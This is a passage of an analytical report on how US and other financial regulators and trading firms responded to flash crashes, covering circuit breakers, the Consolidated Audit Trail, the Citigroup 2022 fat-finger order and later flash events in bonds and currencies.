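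In place of Regulation AT, the CFTC proposed three principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, it must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and it must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Earlier rules had focused on sudden price moves, but the principles also cover disruptions such as a flood of messages that blocks other traders' access or the sudden shutdown of a market maker's systems. Exchanges can choose their own methods as long as these are reasonable.

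*CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), published by FIA, the futures industry's trade association, says the new plan was "based on extensive discussions" with the association's members and others. The law firm Morgan Lewis told clients that exchanges might not have to add any controls, and Tarbert said exchanges had already developed rules that fitted the principles. The CFTC adopted the principles that December. They have lasted more than five years, but this shows little about how strong regulation is, because the exchanges were largely complying from the start.

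The change also moved responsibility away from trading firms. An exchange can check every order it receives, but it cannot see what the same firm is sending to other exchanges. The firm can see all of its own orders, and Regulation AT would have required it to check them.

### The audit trail's long fight over money and privacy

The Consolidated Audit Trail was the slowest response to the flash crash. The SEC adopted Rule 613, which required it, in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

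The Consolidated Audit Trail records each order from the moment a broker receives it until it is filled or canceled, including when it passes between firms. The SEC's older system, electronic blue sheets, covers only completed trades, so it is of little use against spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel.

Even so, the audit trail would have missed the most important part of the flash crash. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not have recorded Waddell & Reed's sale or Navinder Sarao's spoof orders. It would still have helped investigators explain why selling spread to individual shares.

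Cost became the main complaint, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) puts the original 2025 budget at over $248 million.

Much of the increase came from more data. The 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the data grew more than tenfold while the budget rose less than fivefold, so the cost per record fell by more than half. Options were a large part of this growth. The number of options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in early 2017 to about 244 billion in 2025. Poor management alone therefore does not explain the higher cost, though critics could still ask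 whether regulators needed all those quotes.

The other objection was about privacy, because the original plan would have put investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the same system as their trades. Chris Iacovella of the American Securities Association, a trade group that led the opposition, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC dropped the requirement for social security numbers and dates of birth in 2020, and for names and addresses of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they had already collected.

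Regulators can still follow one customer's trading across several brokers because the system gives each customer a code, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. This slows investigators somewhat but greatly reduces what a thief could steal, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a system whose main purpose is to reconstruct events.

The dispute over who should pay went to court. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers, who were already paying their own share. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, and the American Securities Association sued. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan, primarily because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass on the cost (FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court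 Win* (2025) reports that the court put its decision on hold to give the SEC time to study the economic effects.

The SEC responded by cutting costs and writing a new plan. It relaxed some requirements in September 2025, and the exchanges approved a 2026 budget of about $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary arrangement that splits the cost of each trade evenly between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Exchanges may not add a new fee to pass on their third directly. Brokers would still pay about $104 million of a $156 million budget, and the trade group returned to court within days. That month the SEC also approved a spending cap and a shorter data storage period (XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026)).

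In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should abolish the audit trail. On 20 November it proposed instead to rescind Rule 613 and run the system itself with money from Congress. Randall says this would save more than $100 million a year in operating costs. Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same data. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments and lists Citadel, Nasdaq and the brokers' trade association, SIFMA, among those who had supported public funding.

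Public funding would end the argument between brokers and exchanges over who pays for the audit trail, but the system would then depend on Congress's annual budget decisions. The industry would have less reason to attack the system or to defend its funding.

### Which kinds of rule survived

Automatic trading limits and controls inside firms have fared better than costly data collection or regulators' access to code. Limit Up-Limit Down, the market-wide circuit breakers, the stub-quote ban and the market access rule are all still in force more than a decade after the SEC approved them. The audit trail has lost its personal data and its first permanent funding plan, and may soon lose the rule that created it. The CFTC never obtained the right to inspect code without a subpoena.

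Some rules do not fit this pattern. Large-trader reporting is data collection, yet it has survived with little controversy, probably because it costs little and affects few people. The audit trail also passes the five-year test. Rule 613 has been in force since 2012, FINRA has fined firms for poor reporting, and even the proposed replacement would preserve most of the data. Regulation AT also contained firm-level controls, which the CFTC dropped along with the source code provision. If the CFTC had proposed the controls separately, at least some of them might have passed, though the industry objected to those too.

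How well a rule lasted depended more on who paid for it than on what type of rule it was. A trading pause costs an exchange little and protects its reputation. A pre-trade control costs a broker more, but it may save the firm from losses like Knight's. The audit trail costs brokers and exchanges many millions of dollars a year, while most of the benefit goes to regulators and the public. Coffee's regulatory sine curve, in which rules weaken as public attention fades, describes the audit trail fairly well but not the trading pauses, which the exchanges themselves proposed and kept renewing.

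Politics also affects which rules last. The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT, and the SEC withdrew the extension of Regulation SCI, after new leaders who wanted lighter regulation took over. The present SEC is also reconsidering rules that have nothing to do with data or code. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that in June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the 2005 trade-through rule, which stops exchanges from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is showing. That rule has lasted two decades, so a commission could also decide to remove the brakes, even though they have survived so far.

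## Did the safeguards work, and did firms learn?

The circuit breakers that US regulators approved after the flash crash were severely tested on 24 August 2015 and in March 2020. They mostly halted trading as designed, but both tests exposed faults that the exchanges then had to fix. Controls inside trading firms have a worse record. In 2022, almost ten years after Knight Capital's failure, a trader at Citigroup clicked past a list of 711 warnings and sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake.

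### August 2015: many pauses, but no market-wide halt

On Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices opened sharply lower after a sell-off in Asia. SPY, the S&P 500 ETF, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close. By 9:35 a.m. it was down 7.8 percent, but five minutes later it was back above its opening price. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC staff's summary of that morning, reports that the number of ETF shares traders were offering to buy or sell near the current price was more than 90 percent below normal.

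SPY had fallen past 7 percent, the first threshold for a market-wide halt, yet trading continued because the circuit breaker follows the official S&P 500 index, which showed a fall of only 5.2 percent. The index used each share's latest price on the exchange that listed it, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing price, so it understated the fall. Prices recovered so quickly that the missed halt probably did little harm, but in a longer crash the same delay could have mattered.

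Trading in individual securities was paused 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, and 1,058 of those pauses were in just 327 exchange-traded products, most of them ETFs. Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but that morning many shares had not opened or had paused, so arbitrageurs could not be sure what an ETF was worth. SEC chair Mary Jo White said that some of these products traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings (Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*).

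Three funds that track the S&P 500 traded very differently on the morning of August 24, 2015, although they hold essentially the same shares. *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), which the SEC commissioned from a consulting firm, found that SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the price of S&P 500 futures, while an iShares fund was paused twice and traded at extreme prices. Between the pauses, the gap between the iShares fund's best buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times the average, compared with about six times for the other two.

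In the iShares fund, few buyers had returned when trading restarted, but the pauses did not necessarily cause the shortage. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the pauses to a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal of bids and offers. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, made the narrower complaint that the rules let exchanges restart trading in different ways. A year later, the exchanges were working on common procedures, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016).

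### March 2020: four halts in ten days

The market-wide circuit breakers had stopped trading on only one day since 1988, in October 1997. Then the coronavirus pandemic triggered them four times in March 2020, each time at the 7 percent threshold.

| Date | Halt began (Eastern) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
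| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges and FINRA reviewed the halts with advisers from large trading firms. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the system worked as intended, and mechanically it did, as all of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading promptly. The 2015 delay did not recur, since on 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its shares had completed their opening auctions.

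Futures trading took about a minute longer to stop. CME Group's staff learned of each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading manually, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. The reopening problem from 2015 also persisted at one exchange. NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX delayed an ETF's reopening auction if the price would have been outside a set range, but Nasdaq did not. ETFs without this protection were more likely to pause again within half an hour. Nasdaq has since added it.

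The Working Group also concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Quoted prices became steadier afterward, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, normally the most volatile part of the day, so prices would probably have steadied somewhat anyway. The halt on 18 March is a better test because it came at midday. The index fell further when trading resumed and then recovered about half of the day's loss, which could have happened whether the halt helped, did harm or had no effect.

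### Do halts calm prices or pull them down?

A trading halt can cause selling before it begins. Suppose the index is down 6 percent and an investor needs cash that day. If trading stops at 7 percent, the investor will have to wait, possibly while the news gets worse, so it makes sense to sell now. If many investors think this way, their sales push the index to 7 percent and trigger the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

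Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model that produces the magnet effect and looked for the effect in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. At each moment they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As that distance shrank, prices swung more, trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicted. But a market gets close to the threshold only when the news is very bad, and such news can produce the same pattern without any magnet effect.

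Hui Chen also doubts that the 2020 halts were necessary. He told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. On this view, investors were reacting sensibly to a pandemic, and the halts only hindered them.

The exchanges disagree. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 percent, partly because the index kept falling after trading resumed. This is weak evidence, since the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, examined the period just before halts and found that traders held back from aggressive trading. WFE represents the exchanges that run the circuit breakers, but Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short interruptions on two European markets and similarly found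 that trading slowed as prices approached the limit.

A Chinese study provides contrary evidence. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of price ceilings on individual shares grew six-fold, by one measure, when the market index came within 3 percent of the threshold for a market-wide halt. However, this estimate comes from a small group of shares during a market collapse.

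Single-stock pauses are much more common than market-wide halts, so researchers can study them more reliably. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compared 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq from June 2010 to June 2014 with similar price moves in the same shares before the rules existed. The one clear benefit was that traders became more willing to bet against a sharp move, probably because they knew a pause would protect them if the move continued. But prices swung more than in the comparison cases, both before a pause and for up to 30 minutes after it, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

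Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found nearly the opposite in Tokyo, where prices swung less after a pause and the gap narrowed. They studied the 500 largest listed firms from 2014 to 2021, and could compare shares over the same period because Tokyo sets its price limits in yen. If the limit is 30 yen, a 1,000-yen share can move 3 percent before trading pauses, but a 1,500-yen share can move only 2 percent. The same news may therefore pause the second share but not the first, for a reason unrelated to either company.

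This is probably the better method, but the result may not apply to the United States. In Tokyo a pause ends as soon as enough opposing orders arrive, typically after about three minutes, and most pauses happen at the opening. A US pause lasts at least five minutes and usually affects a small, thinly traded share. Kasahara and Yamada also found smaller benefits for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling. So pauses seem most useful when a share temporarily lacks buyers, as Accenture did when it fell to a cent in 2010, and less useful when bad news affects the whole market.

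There is also some evidence that a pause in one share helps others. *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, by Brugler, Linton and colleagues, found that when one share paused on the London Stock Exchange, those still trading became easier to trade and less volatile.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

Trading pauses take effect only after prices have moved, so firms still need pre-trade controls. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup's London trading arm to sell futures on a world share index. A trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later investigated, and its *Final Notice* (2024) describes in detail what went wrong.

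A spreadsheet tool for building such orders was unavailable that morning, so the trader typed the order straight into Citigroup's order system. The screen had separate boxes for the value of the shares and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

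The trader checked the total, but a second fault hid the mistake. The total was the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because a data feed had failed, the system used a default price of −1 and showed a total of −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. Most were soft blocks, which traders could override. The soft block on the order's total value should have been the most useful, but it showed only that the system could not find the total because market data were missing. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the whole list. Some warnings were hard blocks, which traders could not override, and they cancelled the largest individual orders. A final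 window gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered them | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
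| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

An execution algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, which greatly limited the damage. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell in total. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 percent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss.

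The monitoring teams did not catch the error. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. This desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. When its staff saw the market fall, they called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team sent its warning email 20 minutes after the orders had stopped. The trader found the mistake after noticing a large and growing bet against European shares in a risk report, and cancelled the orders at 9:10.

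A hard limit on the basket's total value would have cancelled everything before it reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since May 2013, but the firm didn't install one in London until 11 days after the accident. Citigroup had also weakened a control that suspended an order if the share's price moved too far. In March 2020, staff raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years, a small case of the drift Vaughan described at NASA.

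### The warnings before the accident

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, shows that Citigroup was told repeatedly from 2018 onward that its controls were weak. In August 2020 Citigroup's auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in the order system, and warned that mistaken orders might disrupt the market. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a warning window and sent an order with the wrong price limits. The trader said the warning came up frequently. The supervisor told Citigroup that same month that its pre-trade checks were insufficient.

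In May 2021 Citigroup had a fault much like Knight's. Staff had switched off a control in its order router because another system already did the same check. A software bug then switched off several other controls, including one that blocked duplicate orders. The router began generating about 600 orders a second for a single share, and produced more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem first, because the control that should have alerted Citigroup was off. Perrow warned that adding safeguards can cause accidents, but this accident came from removing one, because the controls depended on each other in a way nobody had noticed.

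Citigroup fixed the 2021 fault within two days, drew up 59 improvements after a review of its controls, and dealt with most of its auditors' findings before the end of May 2022. But the repairs were slow or narrow, and the most important limit was still missing in London. In January 2022, three months before the $444 billion order, the supervisor pointed out that the review had not addressed its request that Citigroup use past incidents and near misses to decide which controls to automate first.

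The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30 percent discount for settling. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Together, the fines were larger than Citigroup's trading loss, which a bank of its size could easily absorb. They probably added more to its incentive to be careful than Knight's fine did to Knight's, which was smaller than the firm's trading loss.

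### Two Sigma and a known weakness

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager with more than $60 billion, left a known weakness unfixed for even longer. Only its engineers could change the code of the computer models it uses to choose investments, but some settings were in a separate database that other staff could edit without approval. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that employees knew of weaknesses by March 2019 and that the firm took more than four years to address them.

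In January 2025 Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle with the SEC, having already repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts (SEC (2025)). That September the SEC charged one of the firm's former model developers with fraud. FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* reports that he allegedly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his pay. If the allegation is true, the changes began more than two and a half years after staff learned of the weaknesses. Better testing could have saved Knight, but Two Sigma's employees already knew about the weaknesses, and the firm needed someone with enough authority to act on them.

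### Would aviation's methods help?

Clearfield and colleagues want trading to copy the US aviation safety system, which has three parts. First, anyone from a mechanic to a pilot can anonymously report errors and near misses, and proof of the report protects them from penalties for honest mistakes. Second, airlines must search their own operating data for signs of danger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted this approach after the 1996 ValuJet crash, when it concluded that its inspectors could not reliably find the flaws in such complex operations. Third, independent investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can recommend that regulators and airlines make changes.

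The Citigroup case supports part of the argument. Citigroup repaired its main controls within two weeks, but regulators did not publish their accounts of the accident until May 2024, two years after it happened. In the meantime, other banks with similar gaps in their controls had no official explanation to learn from. A safety board could have published earlier because it would not have had to prove a breach or settle a fine.

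Such a board could also have filled a gap in the response to August 2015. The SEC staff's report was full of data, but InvestmentNews noted that it reached no conclusion about why the slide occurred and proposed no remedy. Since 2022, an SEC order has required the exchanges to analyse any market-wide halt and send the SEC their recommendations. This is closer to aviation's approach, but the exchanges are judging a system they run themselves.

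Near-miss reports might not have prevented these failures. Citigroup already had reports from its auditors, its supervisor and its own earlier incidents, and Two Sigma's staff knew about the firm's weaknesses for years. More reports help only if managers have to act on them, and protection from penalties could reduce the pressure to act. The Two Sigma case also shows that a weakness can lead to deliberate abuse as well as honest mistakes.

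Trading firms also have more to hide than airlines, because a useful report might reveal how a strategy works. The fight over source code showed how little firms trust a government agency with that information. Pilots have a personal reason to report danger because they are on the plane, whereas a trader who admits a mistake may lose a bonus or a job. Clearfield and colleagues accept that the SEC would need a different culture and much more technical knowledge.

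These objections apply more to anonymous reporting than to independent investigation. A safety board could leave out trading secrets and still explain that a bank lacked a limit on the total size of an order. It could also work alongside enforcement, as in aviation, where the FAA can punish deliberate violations while the NTSB looks for causes.

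## Did later crashes come to be treated as normal?

The circuit breakers tested in 2015 and 2020 protect the share market. Between 2014 and 2019, prices also jumped and reversed within minutes in US government bonds, sterling and the yen, where much of the trading had no circuit breaker. Officials looked into all three episodes, but each account was shorter than the one before, and only the first led to a binding rule.

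| | US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Yen, 3 January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 10-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points, then rebounded | Pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar | Yen rose 3 percent against the dollar |
| Speed | 12 minutes, including the rebound | A few minutes | About 30 seconds |
| Official account | Report by staff of five US agencies, nine months later | Report by a committee of central bankers, three months later | Short section of an Australian central bank report, a month later |
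| Finding | No single cause | Several factors | Three likely factors |
| What followed | Trade reporting, and a dealer rule that a court struck down | Lessons for a voluntary code | No new rule |

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries. A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at the current price, so the yield falls when the price rises. At 9:33 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the 10-year Treasury yielded 2.02 percent. Six minutes later the yield was 1.86 percent, and by 9:45 it was back up to 1.99 percent. The bond's price had risen by roughly 1.4 percent and then lost most of the gain.

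A move of that size is common for one company's shares but unusual in the world's most liquid government bond market, and no news explained it. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), the range had been wider on only three days since 1998, and each of those days had brought major news about interest rates or the economy.

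The staff found heavy trading and a thin order book, the same combination as in the 2010 flash crash. Volume was six to ten times its average, while displayed bids and offers had shrunk to about a fifth of their usual amount. Firms that trade with their own money, almost entirely by software, did more than half of the trading. They kept the gap between their buying and selling prices narrow but offered to trade much less. Banks widened theirs and for a while offered few or no bonds for sale.

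This time there was no giant order to blame. Firms traded with themselves unusually often, probably because one of a firm's algorithms was buying what another was selling. Such trades made up almost 15 percent of trading in the 10-year bond while the price was rising, compared with 5.6 percent on ordinary days. The staff could not say whether these trades had contributed to the move.

Trading never stopped, and the platforms the staff studied did not cancel any trades. But the platforms for trading the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers, so the market recovered without one. The limited harm is therefore poor evidence that safeguards contained the move. Institutions don't seem to have treated the event as normal, because five agencies investigated a 12-minute move that had reversed itself. CME Group also added price limits for some interest-rate futures that December, before the investigation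 finished.

### How the dealer rule ended in court

The staff proposed a review of trade reporting and a study of whether some automated trading firms should have to register. Trade reporting came first, and brokers have had to report their Treasury trades to FINRA since July 2017. In March 2024, FINRA began publishing individual trades in the newest bonds at the end of each day. These changes filled a gap, since the staff had written their report without data on dealers' trades with their customers.

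Registration took much longer. US law requires dealers, but not traders, to register with the SEC. Many firms that now made markets in Treasuries counted as traders. On 6 February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have made more of them dealers. McDermott's *SEC's Dealer Rule Vacated* explains that, roughly, a firm would have had to register if it regularly offered to both buy and sell near the best price, or if it earned its money mainly from the gap between buying and selling prices. Registered firms would also have had to join a self-regulatory organization such as FINRA.

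The tests described market making without naming it, so they also covered firms that did not think of themselves as market makers. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal District Court Vacates the Security and Exchange Commission's Expanded Dealer Rule* cites observers who said the Federal Reserve would have had to register if the SEC had not exempted it. The SEC had approved the rule by three votes to two, and associations of private fund managers sued in March. A crypto industry group brought a second case because the rule was not limited to Treasuries.

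On 21 November 2024 a federal judge in Texas ruled for both groups. The judge found that the SEC had exceeded the powers Congress gave it and struck down the entire rule (Venable's *Federal Judge Finds SEC Dealer Rule Outside Statutory Authority* (2024)). Firms had until 2025 to comply, so none ever had to change how they traded. The SEC dropped its appeal in February 2025.

Ten years after the crash, regulators had better data but no new power over the firms that did most of the trading. The CFTC had also tried and failed to register automated traders in futures. In the Treasury case, though, a court stopped the SEC from acting, so the lack of new power there doesn't show that officials had lost interest. Registration probably would not have prevented the 2014 episode anyway, because regulators already supervised the banks that stopped offering bonds that morning.

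### Sterling and the yen

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell from $1.26 to $1.15 and then rebounded to $1.24, The Independent reported. The Markets Committee, a forum of senior central bank officials, investigated with the Bank of England's help and attributed the fall to several factors (BIS, *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee*, 2017). Few people were trading at that hour, and some staff on duty knew less about which algorithms suited such a quiet market. Stop-loss orders added to the selling.

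Traders who were hedging options did too. A bank that has sold customers protection against a fall in the pound can limit its own risk by selling pounds as the price drops. Portfolio insurers did much the same with shares in 1987.

The committee's full report also describes a safeguard that may have worsened the pound's fall. CME Group's automatic limits interrupted trading in sterling futures, and some firms that used futures prices to set their currency quotes then stopped quoting. This gives some support to Perrow's prediction that safeguards will contribute to later accidents, although the pound was already falling when the limits took effect.

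The committee passed its lessons to the group writing the FX Global Code, a set of principles for currency traders. Under the code, firms should consider the disruption their trading might cause and supervise their algorithms, but compliance is voluntary. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, stressed that "systemic" institutions had suffered no material losses. The BBC's *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says* broadened this considerably, to no significant losses for traders in general. But anyone whose stop-loss order sold pounds at $1.15 got over 7 percent less than the price after the rebound.

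The yen moved even faster on 3 January 2019, rising 3 percent against the US dollar in about 30 seconds at 9:36 a.m. in Sydney. The Australian dollar then fell 3 percent against the US dollar within two minutes. Normally, someone who bought $10,000 with yen and immediately sold it back would have lost about 200 yen because of the gap between the buying and selling prices. For a short time that morning, the loss would have been between 10,000 and 30,000 yen.

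The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Recent Japanese Yen Flash Event* (2019) suggests three causes. Japanese individuals had borrowed yen to invest in currencies with higher interest rates, and their brokers automatically closed these positions as losses grew. The event happened on a public holiday in Japan, at the quietest hour of the trading day. Some market makers' algorithms also switch off in unusual conditions. The bank found no wider damage and added the episode to a "growing list".

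Two of these causes, the quiet hour and automatic selling, had appeared in the sterling report two years earlier. Officials understood the weakness and had accepted it, much as NASA's engineers accepted damage to the O-rings. By April 2019, *Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019) described such moves as a recognized type with a standard list of features.

The yen crash is therefore the clearest of the three cases of lowered standards. A 3 percent move in half a minute, without news, received only a few pages of explanation. The sterling case is more mixed, because the inquiry was serious but imposed no requirements. But currencies trade around the clock on many platforms in many countries, so no single regulator could have halted trading. Central banks may reasonably have decided that brief price jumps were easier to tolerate than to prevent.

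### Thousands of tiny crashes

Far smaller crashes happen in individual shares all the time. Nanex, a market data company, counted a mini flash crash whenever a share's price moved at least ten times in the same direction, up or down, within 1.5 seconds, for a total change of more than 0.8 percent.

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day. One co-author worked for Nanex. The researchers also found that the pattern of event sizes changed for events lasting less than about a second. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realize that the king is in checkmate, so they concluded that machines trade only with each other below this timescale.

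Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader looks at the last *m* price moves and follows one of 2^(*m*+1) possible strategies. If 100 traders look at nine moves, there are 1,024 strategies, so few traders share one. Their orders mostly cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of around 10, the square root of 100. If they look at only three moves, there are 16 strategies, with about six traders following each. Groups of traders then buy or sell together, and the imbalance grows in proportion to the number of traders. Very fast algorithms have little time to process information, so in this theory they crowd into the same strategies and cause sudden jumps.

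The model reproduces the pattern, but other researchers have simpler explanations. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) examined 5,140 events from four volatile months and traced 68 percent to intermarket sweep orders. Traders can use these orders to exploit a gap in the trade-through rule, which protects only the best price on each exchange. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a bid for 100 shares at $10.00, and the next bids are $9.90 on A and $9.99 on B. A trader with 600 shares to sell can send 100 to B and 500 to A. This satisfies the rule, but 400 shares sell at $9.90 or less while the $9.99 bid on B goes unfilled.

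A single large order can also cause a mini flash crash. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) studied 5,529 events in large US shares in 2007 and 2008. In about 60 percent of them, one order moved the best price by at least half a percent. A person could have placed such an order, so these events don't require machines reacting to each other. However, the study's data were accurate only to the second, which makes it hard to tell one large order from a burst of small ones.

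The newest counts suggest mini crashes have become more common. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 in 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day in January, when traders were rushing to buy back shares they had bet against. Even without those, the total nearly doubled. But a fixed threshold of 0.8 percent catches more events when markets are volatile, so the rise doesn't prove the market has become more fragile. The researchers attribute the crashes to brief shortages of bids and offers, and think it matters little whether people or machines cause these shortages.

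Limit Up-Limit Down does not prevent mini crashes, because a move of 0.8 percent is well inside its 5 percent band. They attract little attention mainly because each does so little damage. The events that Golub and colleagues studied moved the price by 2.45 percent on average, so someone who sold $5,000 of shares at the bottom of an average one would have lost about $120. Ignoring them would be a mistake if they were early signs of something larger. Johnson's group compares them to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage and notes that bank shares had the most of them before and during the 2008 financial crisis. But bank shares were unusually volatile then, which would explain the link even if mini crashes were not a warning sign. On present evidence, it seems reasonable to ignore mini crashes and tolerate the small losses.

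### Whether fast traders stay or leave

The danger of a larger crash depends partly on what HFT firms do during it. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examined the most extreme 0.1 percent of ten-second price changes. On average, HFT firms traded against a sharp move in a single share, which helped slow it, but they took more liquidity than they supplied when several shares moved at once. The study found little evidence that HFT firms caused these moves.

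*High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) studied 148 flash crashes in 37 large French shares in 2013 and reached a harsher conclusion, that high-frequency trading firms made the crashes worse while slower traders supplied the missing bids. Even market makers whom the exchange rewarded for quoting did not supply enough bids. The exchange had limits on price moves, but none of the crashes triggered them.

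The two studies measured different things. On 25 June 2013 the French engineering company Technip lost 2.35 percent in about 15 minutes, but its worst ten-second fall that day was only 0.25 percent and came before the crash, so a search for extreme ten-second moves would miss the event. The French records also identify high-speed trading by investment banks, which accounted for 61 percent of all trades and which many other datasets leave out. The speed of the crash does not explain all of the disagreement, because *HFTs and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) found that HFT firms worsened extreme moves in US shares that lasted just 1.5 seconds.

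Brogaard et al. and Bellia et al. agree that high-frequency trading firms are least helpful when many shares fall together, which is when other investors need them most. Years of small, isolated crashes that reversed quickly are therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a big one.

### Two readings from outside finance

Cliff and Northrop, in *The Global Financial Markets*, a report for the UK government, apply Vaughan's normalization of deviance to trading. They describe the world's markets as a system of systems, which independent firms build and run in parts without an overall design. Firms push their software a little faster or further than before, and when nothing terrible happens, they treat the new practice as the starting point for the next step. Cliff and Northrop regard the 2010 flash crash as a near miss. If the fall had come just before the close, US markets would have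 shut with prices at their lowest, and Asian markets would have opened to news of a huge, unexplained crash. They want researchers to simulate the whole market, as meteorologists do with the weather, to find dangerous failures before they happen.

This reading fits the yen better than the Treasury market, where officials did treat the event as deviant. It is also harder to apply to markets than to the shuttle, because any damage to the O-rings departed from a known standard, while nobody had specified how far the yen could safely move in a minute.

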